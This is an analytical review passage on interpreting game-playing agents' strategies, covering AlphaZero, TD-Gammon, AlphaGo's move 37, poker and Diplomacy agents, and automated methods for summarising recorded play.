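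If the gaps are real, the agent gained more rating points in games from tactical openings, but it did not necessarily learn tactics first. One way to check is to compare how much of each gain had happened by 64,000 steps. Between 32,000 and 128,000 steps, the agent gained a total of 517 points in the tactical openings and 466 in the positional ones. By 64,000 steps it had made 71% of its tactical gain and 74% of its positional gain. On this measure positional skill came slightly earlier, but the difference is too small to rely on.

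In both pairings, the later checkpoint also won far more games per loss in the positional openings than in the others. Its Elo gain there is smaller because so many of the games were drawn.

The test also does not isolate either skill, because a game that starts in the Najdorf Sicilian may become a quiet endgame, and one that starts in the Berlin Defence may be decided by a short combination. It does not cover the period before 32,000 steps either, when one skill may have been well ahead of the other. The earliest pairing in Kramnik's sample does not help here, since a score of 100 to nil corresponds to no finite rating difference. McGrath and colleagues call the result "circumstantial evidence". A more direct test would score the agent's moves in tactical and quiet positions separately, at many checkpoints and in several training runs, and compare when each skill reached a set fraction of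 its final level, such as half.

### Sadler and Regan on AlphaZero's style

For *Game Changer* (2019), Sadler and Regan had access to unpublished games and evaluations from DeepMind and talked to the people who built AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues say the pair analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games. The book covers the fully trained agent, mostly in games against Stockfish 8.

Three themes recur in expert readings of AlphaZero's games. AlphaZero often advances a rook's pawn, the pawn on the outermost file, to h4 and beyond, until it stands close to the opposing king. It also gives up pawns or pieces for long-term advantages such as space, time or a weakened enemy king's position, with no immediate way to win the material back. Finally, it keeps its own pieces mobile while restricting its opponent's, including the king. In one game, Stockfish's queen ended up in the corner with only one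 legal move.

These themes combine in a game they call "Endgame class". AlphaZero, playing Black, had two bishops against a bishop and a knight, and each side also had two rooks and six pawns. AlphaZero's pawn on a3 blocked White's pawn on a2. Sadler expected AlphaZero to exchange a bishop for White's knight on d4, invade on the light squares and attack the pawn on a2. He writes that this was probably not a bad plan.

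AlphaZero instead played 31... c5, and White's knight went back to c2 to attack the pawn on a3, which Sadler had considered one of Black's strongest assets. AlphaZero let White take it: 32... g5 33. Nxa3 g4 34. Kg1 g3. In return, AlphaZero had pawns on g3 and h4 that kept White's king off f2 and h2 and hemmed in White's bishop. White's knight was at the edge of the board, and the a-file was open for Black's rooks. Twelve moves later, a bishop check on c4 shut the king in. AlphaZero then exchanged off one of White's more active rooks and advanced its c-pawn. When the game ended on move 57, White's knight was on f6, normally a fine square, but it could not help stop the pawn.

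The moves fit Sadler and Regan's explanation that AlphaZero gave up the pawn to restrict White's pieces. AlphaZero could also have played them if the two plans were about equally good and its choice between them was arbitrary. Search statistics can help distinguish these cases, and the book prints some for another game. At move 30 of "Exactly how to attack", the prior probability was 29.8% for 30. Bd3 and 10.2% for 30. d5. After the search had examined 64 positions, the expected score was 60.1% for 30. Bd3 and 87.1% for 30. d5. This was still early in the search, but a gap that wide suggests the choice mattered. Similar figures for 31... c5 and Sadler's alternative would show how much depended on the pawn sacrifice.

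Sadler and Regan also suggest an explanation for AlphaZero's overall style. AlphaZero evaluates a position by averaging over the lines it has searched, whereas Stockfish uses the evaluation of the single best line. They think averaging may lead AlphaZero towards positions that are promising in general, even when no single line wins. They looked for support in its games against Stockfish, but AlphaZero also differs from Stockfish in its network, so the network could explain the style in those games instead. One could test the idea by giving the same network a search that uses only the best line and checking whether the style changes.

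The book explains its themes through illustrative games, which do not show how often AlphaZero plays this way. Most of AlphaZero's games in its 1,000-game match with Stockfish were draws, in which the same pawn advances may have achieved little. Silver and colleagues released 210 of the games against Stockfish, along with a selection of 20 that Sadler made. Anyone could count how often each program pushed a rook's pawn towards the opposing king in the 210 games. If Stockfish did so nearly as often, the advance would not be particularly characteristic of AlphaZero.

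Sadler told DeepMind that AlphaZero imposes its style across a very wide range of positions and openings. His comment is evidence that the finding extends to other positions, but a different opponent might have kept its queen and king more active.

Human players have also advanced the rook's pawn in this way. Sadler and Regan point to a 2007 game in which the teenage Magnus Carlsen, later world champion, played 15. h4 against Vasily Ivanchuk and used the pawn much as AlphaZero does. Humans had therefore played the move before and had not rejected it, so anything unfamiliar must lie in how often AlphaZero plays it or in which positions. *A model Grunfeld for White* (Sadler, 2021) describes another chess program, Komodo, as pushing rook's pawns on both wings "AlphaZero-style". This is only one game, so it doesn't show how often Komodo plays this way, but it does show that the pattern is not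 unique to AlphaZero.

DeepMind's announcement suggests that AlphaZero places less value on material, while the regression found piece values close to the conventional ones. Both can be true. In the journal version, the researchers divided every piece's weight by the weight of a pawn, so the results show how many pawns a knight is worth but not how a pawn compares with an open file. The weights are also averages over positions from human games, and few of those positions will resemble the ones in which AlphaZero sacrifices material. An agent with conventional piece values will still give up a pawn if it gets enough in return, so a sacrifice alone is not evidence that it values pawns less.

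Matthew Lai, an engineer on AlphaZero, gave Sadler and Regan a possible explanation for why it might find such compensation more often. Conventional programs at the time applied a concept like mobility with little regard for the position, so they had to give it a low weight to avoid mistakes. A neural network can learn to give mobility a high weight only in positions where it matters. The regression cannot test this explanation because it fits a single weight for mobility to all positions.

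### The objection that readers see only human concepts

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) cite Sadler and Regan's book when they object to studying AlphaZero by extracting patterns from its games, such as its tendency to play a4 and h4. They argue that people who do this still see what the machine knows through what humans know, and that this bias limits what they can find.

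The bias could lead a reader to overlook a pattern for which chess players have no concept, or to give a pattern a familiar name that only partly fits. In the review *Game changer*, Keene (2019) reports the book's conclusion that AlphaZero plays in the style of the former world champion Garry Kasparov, in that it is aggressive, willing to sacrifice, and careful of its own king. Chess players learn a lot quickly from that comparison, but it directs attention away from the games where AlphaZero doesn't resemble Kasparov.

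There is some evidence that AlphaZero's network has learned features that human chess terms don't describe. David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaZero, told Sadler and Regan that it might learn features that are useful to it but hard for people to interpret. McGrath and colleagues split the network's internal activity into recurring patterns without using any chess concepts, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Some of these could be unfamiliar chess ideas, but others may come from the method, for example because the researchers chose the wrong number of patterns to extract.

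The regression is open to the same objection as the readings, because chess programmers wrote the six Stockfish scores in it. Kramnik's reading and the regression both indicate that king safety became important after 32,000 steps, and both rely on a human concept to do so. Their agreement makes it more likely that the concept describes something real in the agent's play, but it doesn't rule out a better description.

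Expectations can also help a reader notice what is unusual. Sadler noticed the sacrifice of the a3 pawn because it contradicted his judgement of the position. Schut and colleagues explain the queen's retreat to c1 by contrasting it with the rook capture that most players would choose.

Analysis of AlphaZero's network has also given some support to at least one claim from reading its games. McGrath and colleagues credit Sadler and Regan's book with suggesting that AlphaZero evaluates material imbalance differently from Stockfish 8. Stockfish's imbalance score compares the mix of pieces on each side and rewards, for instance, two bishops against a bishop and a knight. After about 100,000 training steps, this score became harder to predict from the later layers of AlphaZero's network, and it contributed almost nothing to predicting the network's value estimate. Both results are what one would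 expect if the book is right. But the probes used to predict the score from the network's layers could detect only simple, linear encodings, so the network may still hold the information in a form they missed.

Schut and colleagues also use human concepts and language, but after the search for new concepts instead of before it. Their method searches the network's activity for candidate concepts without human labels, which avoids restricting the search to ideas that players already have. They then rely on grandmasters to validate what it finds. They say the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying, and describe the one behind the queen's retreat roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board.

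Researchers can test a human description of AlphaZero's style without knowing how the network represents the board. They could ask strong players to predict AlphaZero's moves in positions from games the players have not seen, after giving half of them the description to read. If those who read it predict more moves correctly, the description has captured something about AlphaZero's play, even if the network's own features divide the game up quite differently. The test would not show how many strategies the description leaves out.

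## Surprising strategies in backgammon, Go, poker and Diplomacy

Few agents have been studied by as many experts as AlphaZero. In backgammon, Go, poker and Diplomacy, much of what people know about an agent's strategies comes from case reports, each describing one striking decision or habit. Some are published analyses of a position, and others are recollections from an interview years later. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented, and includes cases from Go, poker and Diplomacy. The backgammon case is much older, and players tested it more thoroughly than the others.

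### TD-Gammon's opening plays

In backgammon, two players roll dice to move fifteen checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A checker alone on a point is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers hold a point, which means the opponent cannot land there. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned the game by self-play, always choosing the move it rated highest. The stronger versions also received some features of the position that human experts consider important.

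For some thirty years, nearly all backgammon experts who opened with a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 used the 1 to "slot", moving a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point and leaving it there alone. If the opponent missed it, the player could bring up a second checker and hold a strong blocking point. The opponent's rear checkers are four points away, so 15 of the 36 possible rolls, or 42%, hit the lone checker. TD-Gammon preferred to "split", using the 1 to move one of its two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point.

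Bill Robertie, a former world champion who had played against TD-Gammon, wrote an article about the program for the magazine *Inside Backgammon* in 1992. It included a comparison of splitting and slotting, in which TD-Gammon played out the position after each move thousands of times. Splitting had the better average result. A few top players then tried it and had some notable tournament successes, and others followed. By 1995, according to Tesauro, the slot had virtually disappeared from tournaments.

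Thousands of games are enough to distinguish a large difference between moves from luck. Suppose the result of a single game has a standard deviation of 1.25 points. With 5,000 games per move, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.025 points. A difference of 0.1 points would then be four standard errors and hard to attribute to the dice. To measure a difference of 0.02 points equally well, the program would need 125,000 games per move.

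TD-Gammon played both sides, so if it misplayed the positions that follow a slot, it would have underrated the slot however many games it played. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, thought its positional judgement far better than his own but found its technique weaker in some simpler positions, such as bringing checkers home past a point the opponent still held. Tesauro replies to this kind of worry that experts had found even a mediocre program's results reliable in most ordinary positions, and that they almost always trusted TD-Gammon's. The tournament successes are evidence from outside the program, but they are rather weak evidence, since top players win some tournaments however they play an opening 1. Results from a second, separately trained program would have been a better check.

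The finding about the opening is useful even if it doesn't extend very far, because every game starts from the same position. Opening rolls are never doubles, so the first player faces this choice in one game in five.

Tesauro's other example is harder to generalise. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used two to hit a blot and hold his 4 point, and the other two to make a block on his 7 point. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved. TD-Gammon would have made the same hit but used the other two moves to advance two rear checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. Experts considered the 21 point a better place for a defensive anchor, which is a point a player holds on the opponent's side so that their checkers can always land there.

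When TD-Gammon played out both options, its own scored nearly a tenth of a point higher. Tesauro takes this and similar results to suggest that the 17 point is generally a much better anchor than people had realised. This position alone cannot support that claim, because Sylvester's roll also involved a hit and a particular arrangement of checkers elsewhere. That would require playing out many positions in which a player can choose between the two anchors.

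### Move 37

Google DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, on thousands of expert games so that it learned how people play, rather than starting from the rules alone. It then had AlphaGo play against versions of itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one.

AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. David Silver, who led the research, recalls in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn from an early age to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. The usual objection to a fifth-line shoulder hit is that the opponent can extend along the fourth line, which secures more territory at the edge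 than a stone facing the centre is worth.

The professional commentator Michael Redmond put the stone for move 37 on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. *what was so great about move 37*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the commentators first thought the move was a "misclick", then didn't understand it, and then called it known to be bad. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, found it odd at first and then beautiful, according to a *Wired* report quoted by the blogger rfmcdonald. He said he had never seen a human play it. Lee later said the move had changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought was merely a machine that calculated probabilities.

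Google said after the match that, according to its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. A text on Google Arts & Culture gives the same figure and attributes it to AlphaGo's calculations. The figure is therefore an estimate from a model of human play rather than a count of human moves in this position, which had probably never occurred before.

A move with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, and the entropy of a player's choices is their average surprise. A probability of 1/10,000 gives 13.3 bits. At move 37 about 325 points were still empty, so a move chosen among them at random would carry only 8.3 bits. The model therefore gave the move a probability about thirty times lower than random choice would, which means it had learned that human players avoid such a move.

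The figure depends on how accurately the model estimates the probability of very rare moves. A network can predict common moves well and still be wrong by a factor of ten about moves it considers very unlikely. Checking the estimate would require collecting a very large number of moves that the model rates at about 1 in 10,000 and counting how many of them people played.

High surprise also doesn't show that a move is good, since most moves that experts never play are bad. Humans can make surprising moves too. According to Google, the model gave the same probability, 1 in 10,000, to AlphaGo's move and to Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, his only win.

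The essay *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have had a very high value in the search to overcome its low prior probability. AlphaGo's search gives each move a bonus proportional to its prior divided by one plus the number of visits so far. An unvisited move with a prior of 0.0001 gets the same bonus as a move with a prior of 0.2 that already has 1,999 visits. If the two looked equally good, the search would hardly ever try the unlikely one. So if the search started from anything like the published figure, the simulations that passed through move 37 must have returned better results than the alternatives, and AlphaGo did not pick it arbitrarily from several equally good moves.

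According to the essay, it is also unclear whether the same trained copy of AlphaGo would have played the move again, because some randomness probably remained in the search. However, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go program that learned by self-play, would have played the same shoulder hit after one other exchange of moves. That makes it unlikely that move 37 was a quirk of a single training run, although two programs with similar training and search could share a mistake.

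The move and KataGo's analysis support the claim that a shoulder hit on the fifth line was good in this position, by the standards of two very strong programs. Silver and colleagues go further and write that the move overturned hundreds of years of thinking, but the old advice could still be right in most positions. One could test the advice by giving KataGo many positions where a fifth-line shoulder hit is possible and comparing the value of the shoulder hit with the value of the move a professional would choose.

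### Overbets, limping and donk betting

In Texas hold'em, players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones and bet as the shared cards appear. In the no-limit form, players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Libratus, which beat top professionals at the two-player no-limit game in 2017, learned by self-play using counterfactual regret minimisation. This method shifts the strategy towards actions that would have done better in earlier hands. Libratus did not use a neural network, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as neural-network-based.

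Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, described Libratus's style in a 2023 interview. He says that people choose their bets in relation to the pot, the money already at stake in the hand. Into a pot of $100 they might bet $25 to $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Top players knew about overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, but had rejected them because they associated them with bad players who push in all their chips for no reason. Brown recalls professionals with the second-best possible hand thinking for five minutes about whether to call. He says that after the match they named overbets as one of the main things they would use more.

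Brown adds that overbets work only with the right balance of hands. A simplified final betting round shows what this means. Suppose that the pot is P and one player bets B, holding a hand that is either certain to win or certain to lose. The opponent holds something in between and has to risk B to win P + B. Calling breaks even when the share of bluffs among the bets is

B / (P + 2B)

A player who bluffs exactly this often collects, on average, the whole pot each time she bets, whether or not the opponent calls. If she bets the size of the pot, a third of her bets can be bluffs, or one for every two strong hands. If she bets $10,000 into a $100 pot, almost half can be bluffs, or nearly one for every strong hand. If 20% of her hands are certain winners, she collects the pot, on average, with 30% of her hands using pot-sized bets and with almost 40% using $10,000 bets.

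Overbetting helps only if the player's strong hands are unlikely to be beaten. If her opponent might hold something better, he will call a huge bet with exactly the hands that beat hers, and the overbet becomes expensive. A player who copies the bet sizes without the right mix of strong hands and bluffs makes the same mistake as the bad players.

One therefore needs to see the cards as well as the size of the bets to recognise the strategy. In most poker games the hands stay hidden unless two players reach the end, but at the end of each day Brown's team gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held. With those logs, anyone could work out how often its overbets were bluffs and compare the share with the formula. Brown instead offers the professionals' discomfort as a sign that Libratus was playing well. This is weak evidence, because in the simplified game an opponent who faces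 perfectly balanced bets loses nothing by choosing wrongly, however long he hesitates. A match between the full Libratus and a version trained without overbets would measure what the overbets contributed.

Pluribus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019) compares its play with two pieces of poker wisdom. One concerns limping, which means entering a hand by matching the big blind, the larger of two compulsory opening bets, instead of raising. Players regard this as a mistake for everyone except the player who has already paid the smaller compulsory bet. Pluribus tried limping early in self-play but gradually stopped, except when it had paid the smaller bet.

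The other concerns donk betting, which means opening the betting in a new round after ending the previous round with a call. Conventional wisdom is that this is a mistake too, because the opponent who bet last round will often bet again, so the player can wait to see what they do. Pluribus made donk bets much more often than professionals do.

Pluribus did not learn from human games, so its agreement with the rule about limping is independent evidence for the rule, at least for play among strong opponents. Its disagreement about donk betting is more ambiguous. A higher frequency doesn't show how much the bets earn, and where betting and waiting are worth about the same, an agent could settle on either, as AlphaZero seems to have done with its replies to the Ruy Lopez. Both habits came from the same training, but a list of surprising strategies would include only donk betting. Someone who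 read only such lists would think that agents reject human advice much more often than they do.

### Naval Germany and abandoned England

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom controls a European power before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win outright. Players write orders for their armies and fleets at the same time, and they can order a unit to support another player's unit or one of their own. They can build new units only in their home centres. In the "no-press" or "gunboat" form, players may not talk, so they have to guess each other's intentions from the moves.

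In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called Diplodocus to play no-press Diplomacy through self-play, with a penalty for departing from a model of human play. They built two variants, Diplodocus-Low, which used a range of penalties that included very weak ones, and Diplodocus-High, which used a stronger minimum penalty.

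Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Meta's negotiating Diplomacy agent Cicero, described the play of Diplodocus to Dharna and colleagues. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mostly fleets early in the game and attacked Scandinavia. This left Germany's border with France weak, because fleets are of little use in defending it. Zijlstra said the strategy was extremely effective because most people playing France thought a naval Germany was no threat and left it alone. In another game Diplodocus, playing England, gave up its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later fought its way back in and finished in an extremely strong position.

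Zijlstra's explanation is that Diplodocus accepts risks that people learn to avoid. Experienced players hold back until they see who is friendly, which gives them steadier results. He suspects they would score better on average if they committed earlier, as Diplodocus does, but he still doesn't play the full German opening because he hates the idea of throwing away a good game. Dharna and colleagues argue more generally that reinforcement learning favours whatever has the highest expected reward, whereas people give extra weight to the worst outcome.

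The scoring rule may explain part of the risk-taking. Bakhtin and colleagues mostly used a rule that divides the square of a player's centre count by the sum of all players' squares. Suppose a player can safely keep four centres while the other six players have five each. That player scores 16/166, or 9.6%. Now suppose a gamble leads half the time to eight centres, with the others holding four or five each, and otherwise to elimination. Success scores 64/178, or 36%, so the gamble scores 18% on average. The expected number of centres is four either way, but the gamble nearly doubles the expected score. An agent trained under this rule should therefore take many risks that would make no sense if each centre counted equally. Training the same agent under a rule that rewards mere survival would show how much of its risk-taking comes from the scoring.

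Diplodocus-High is hard to reconcile with the general contrast. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three experts to read tournament games without knowing which agent was which. One of them called Diplodocus-High's tactics unadventurous and described the agent as "practical" and "boring". Yet it was also trained with reinforcement learning, and it scored as well as the bolder variant. Zijlstra doesn't say which variant he is describing.

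The experts' opinions of Diplodocus-Low show how much an assessment depends on which games the expert sees. Two rated it exceptional or very strong, and one of them admired how it fought back from positions that looked lost. The third rated it very weak because it "seemed to abandon its own position in many cases to pursue questionable adventures", most of which failed. As England, it had units in Portugal and kept its home centres only because its neighbours were busy elsewhere. This sounds like the habit that Zijlstra admired, seen in a game where it went badly. No two experts read any of the same games, and each read seven, one for each power, so each saw the agent play England only once.

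The tournament results are a better measure of the agent's overall strength. Each of the 200 games had six human players and one agent. Diplodocus-Low averaged 26% of the score over 50 games and Diplodocus-High 27%, each with a standard error of four percentage points, where an equal share would be 14.3%. So the expert who called Diplodocus-Low very weak was probably wrong about its strength. But this doesn't show that the abandonments helped, because the agent could have scored well despite them if the rest of its play was good enough.

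Success also depended on the other players. DORA, an agent that had learned by self-play without any human data, averaged only 13% against the same group of people. Bakhtin and colleagues mention earlier research in which two agents, trained separately and equally well, each looked very weak when all the other players were copies of the other agent. Naval Germany likewise works as long as France stays away, but people playing France may stop doing so once they have seen the strategy a few times.

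In one game, Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of the home centres of Zijlstra, who was playing Austria. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered supports for his units that had no tactical purpose. He read this as an offer to cooperate, relaxed his defences, and suffered a crippling attack. The supports may have been a signal, perhaps learned from human players, who signal this way. They may also have resulted from an action bias. If a unit has nothing useful to do, all its orders are worth about the same, and the agent may give any of them. One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether Diplodocus supports a neighbour more often when it would gain from that neighbour's trust.

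### Anecdotes as evidence

Dharna and colleagues invited researchers to send in stories of AI systems that had surprised their creators, and approached some people they already knew had such a story. This is a sensible way to find out what can happen, but it doesn't show how often, because nobody sends in games in which the agent did what everyone expected, and few people remember odd moves that led nowhere.

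A selection effect also makes unusual moves look better than they are. AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee, so even a move that didn't improve its chances of winning would probably have come from a game it won. Spectators are then likely to remember it as the move that decided the game.

People also tend to come up with the reasons for a move after seeing it. Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher, watched move 37 with colleagues at the company's London office. He recalls that they spent an hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be, and that he didn't grasp how unexpected the move was until he saw the public reaction. An explanation made after the move may be correct, but people can't test it on the same move that prompted it.

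The interview with Silver that Dharna and colleagues reprint also contains an error. Silver places AlphaGo Zero's discovery of human joseki in its 40-day training run, but the published timeline comes from the three-day run. Neither this nor the mistake about Libratus affects the strategies themselves. But the collection's stories are meant to be checked for accuracy, and these two errors are a reason to check technical details in the original papers.

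A well-documented case report establishes that a behaviour is possible and that it sometimes goes along with success. This can be enough to refute a rule that allows no exceptions. If players believe that a fifth-line shoulder hit is always bad, one example proves them wrong, provided that someone has shown that the move itself was good and not just that its player won. But a single case is very little evidence about how often a strategy succeeds. If a strategy succeeds in the only game in which anyone tried it, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, even if nobody selected that game for its result.

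Case reports also help researchers decide what to count next. Based on Zijlstra's account, they could compare Diplodocus's scores as Germany with and without an early fleet. The human tournament is too small for this. Its two Diplodocus variants played 100 games between them, so they played Germany about 14 times if powers were assigned evenly. Single-game scores had a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, so detecting a five-point benefit at two standard errors would take about 250 games with an early fleet and 250 without. Other agents could easily play the opponents in that many games, but the benefit Zijlstra describes depends on how people react when they are playing France.

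## Automated summaries of recorded play

A trained agent can produce millions of games, but an expert can closely read only a few hundred. Researchers have written programs that condense recorded play into short summaries, such as a handful of video clips, a set of measurements or a page of text. These programs cannot find behaviour that is missing from the recordings, so their results depend on the number and variety of games recorded.

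### What a sample of games can miss

Suppose that a behaviour occurs in a share p of an agent's games. The chance that n independent games contain no example of it is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a behaviour does not appear in a sample of 100 games, its rate could still be as high as 3%. This limit applies to each of the 100-game samples that Vladimir Kramnik read. After 10,000 games without the behaviour, the limit falls to 0.03%, or about one game in 3,300. An agent that plays a million games at that rate would still show the behaviour about 300 times.

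The formula assumes that games are independent, which is often wrong. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy with negotiation, and collected 128 games at each training step, in eight groups of 16. Within a group, every game used the same random seed for the other players. If a behaviour depends entirely on what the other players do, it may appear in all 16 games of a group or in none. The 128 games then amount to only eight independent observations, and solving the equation exactly raises the limit from 2.3% to 31%. The dependence is probably weaker than this, but someone would have to measure it before relying on the lower figure. In the worst case, 10,000 games of self-play without sampled moves could all be identical, and the limit would be 95%.

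The limit also applies only to circumstances that came up in the recorded games. In 100 games of Diplomacy, an agent plays Germany about 14 times. A habit it shows only as Germany, like Diplodocus's early fleets, could occur in 19% of its games as Germany and still not appear in those 14.

Automated summaries can also miss behaviour that the recordings contain. If a method detects a behaviour every time it occurs but reports none in n games, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of games with that behaviour is about 3/n. If the method detects it in only a share r of the games where it occurs, the limit rises to about 3/(rn). With 100 games and a detection rate of 30%, the limit is 10% instead of 3%.

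### Clips of important moments

Sports scouts often judge players from highlight videos. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote an algorithm that makes such videos of game-playing agents. As input, it needs the agent, a simulator of the game and the agent's action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. The importance of a situation is the gap between its best and worst actions:

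I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Amir and Amir tried this on Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while being chased by ghosts. In an invented example, the agent is in an empty corridor where going left is worth 1,200 points and going right 1,190, so the importance is the difference, 10. If a ghost is waiting on the right, going right may be worth only 300, which raises the importance to 900. The algorithm ran 50 games and kept the five most important situations. It showed each one as a clip of 40 consecutive states, including ten after the important one, so that viewers could see what led up to the decision and what followed.

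The five most important situations may be nearly identical. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new situation is more important.

To test the clips, the researchers trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents whenever they picked the better agent. HIGHLIGHTS increased the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 2.4 compared with randomly chosen clips, and by a factor of 12 compared with clips from the start of play. If random clips led to correct choices half the time, the factor of 2.4 would mean 70% with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were especially misleading when people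 compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on.

A second experiment with 48 people confirmed the advantage over random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the basic version only for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they chose. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS helped people choose between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but it made them no more confident than random clips did.

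Choosing the better agent is easier than predicting what it will do, and neither experiment tested predictions. Amir and Amir suggest measuring them in later work. They also say that a summary should convey how often each situation arises, since people may give too much weight to one event. Without that information, a viewer who sees five narrow escapes cannot tell whether they happen in every game or once in 50 games.

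The formula would also work badly in chess, because it depends on the worst action and almost every position has a terrible move available. Suppose the two best moves have values of 0.10 and 0.09, and another move loses the queen and has a value of −0.90. The importance is 1.0, although the agent's real choice, between the two best moves, hardly matters. Amir and Amir recognise that the formula has this problem in games with many actions. Choosing clips this way would not single out a quiet move like AlphaZero's queen retreat to c1, whose purpose emerges slowly.

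### Measuring and grouping behaviour

Biologists who study foraging animals record where they go and look for phases and regularities in the paths. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) does the same with agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it and has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Food patches run out and recover slowly, so remembering several is useful. At each step, the agent earns 0.5 points if its health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one below half. It earns nothing extra for exploring.

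The researchers analysed a log of the agent's positions, actions, surroundings and internal activity at every step. They plotted the paths, cut them into segments and measured how evenly the agent covered the map. They found that in a new landscape, a fully trained agent first loops out from its starting point and back, each time in a new direction. It then makes fairly direct trips between food patches it has already found, with some exploration in between. The agents were no longer learning during these tests and had not seen the landscapes before, so the finding extends to new maps of the same kind.

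The measurements also showed differences that were not visible in the scores. Early in training, agents mostly stayed near the starting point, a habit the researchers call "fishing". After about 20,000 training iterations, they abruptly began to travel farther and make more tools. In a separate comparison, agents that could see only what was in front of them ended up with scores similar to those of agents with an all-round view, but they explored farther early in training and often searched small areas more densely.

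A clustering algorithm can automate this kind of grouping. It describes each stretch of play by a list of numbers, such as the distance covered, the number of turns and the time spent eating, and groups stretches with similar lists. Nobody has to name the behaviours in advance, so an unfamiliar strategy could form a group of its own. However, the groups depend on the measurements. If these leave out predators, the algorithm may put fleeing from a predator and walking straight to food into the same group. With only a few groups, it can also put a rare behaviour in with a common one.

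Simmons-Edler and colleagues also examined why an agent returned to one food patch rather than another. They fitted a regression to its choices, taking each choice to occur 50 steps before the agent ate. Agents preferred patches that they had visited recently, where they had seen more cows (the food in this game) and had eaten less often, and they avoided patches where they had met predators. Nearby water did not affect their choices.

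The agents also favoured patches where they had been worse at predicting their own position. In a later article of the same name for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) say that this preference appeared only in some runs, so it may be a habit of particular agents, like AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin Defence. The article suggests that agents prefer recently visited patches because they remember them more clearly. Agents might also prefer these patches because they tend to be closer. Giving an agent two equally distant patches, one visited recently and one long ago, would help to separate the two explanations.

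The most ambitious claim is that the agents plan ahead. The researchers used the network's internal activity to predict where an agent would be 50 to 100 steps later, and their predictions were better than a simple baseline's. But an agent that follows habitual routes would also be predictable without planning. The result also depended on an additional training objective, which was to estimate the agent's current position. When agents were trained without it, the predictions were no better than the baseline's, so the finding doesn't extend to agents trained only on the game's reward.

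The study did not test whether these descriptions help people predict the agents' play. The regression comes closest to a prediction, since it estimates which patch an agent will choose. A significant coefficient shows that a factor affects the choice, but not how often the regression's predictions would be right.

### Rules and programs

A summary is easier to check if it can be run as a program. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, learned chess strategies as rules written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each rule recommends a move when certain conditions hold. For example, a short list of conditions can exactly define a fork, a move after which one piece attacks two opposing pieces at once.

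The input is a set of positions, the moves players made in them, and examples of moves they did not make. The researchers also supply a vocabulary of terms such as "attacks". A program called Popper then searches for combinations of these terms that match as many of the players' moves and as few of the other moves as possible.

Krishnan and colleagues learned rules from 1,297 positions and tested them on 100 more. Their measures include coverage, the share of positions in which a rule applies, and divergence, the average difference between a chess engine's evaluations of the rule's move and the player's. Suppose a rule applies in 20 of the 100 positions. In 12 of these it recommends the player's own move, and in the other eight it recommends a move whose evaluation differs by half a pawn. Its coverage is 20% and its divergence is 8 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.2 pawns.

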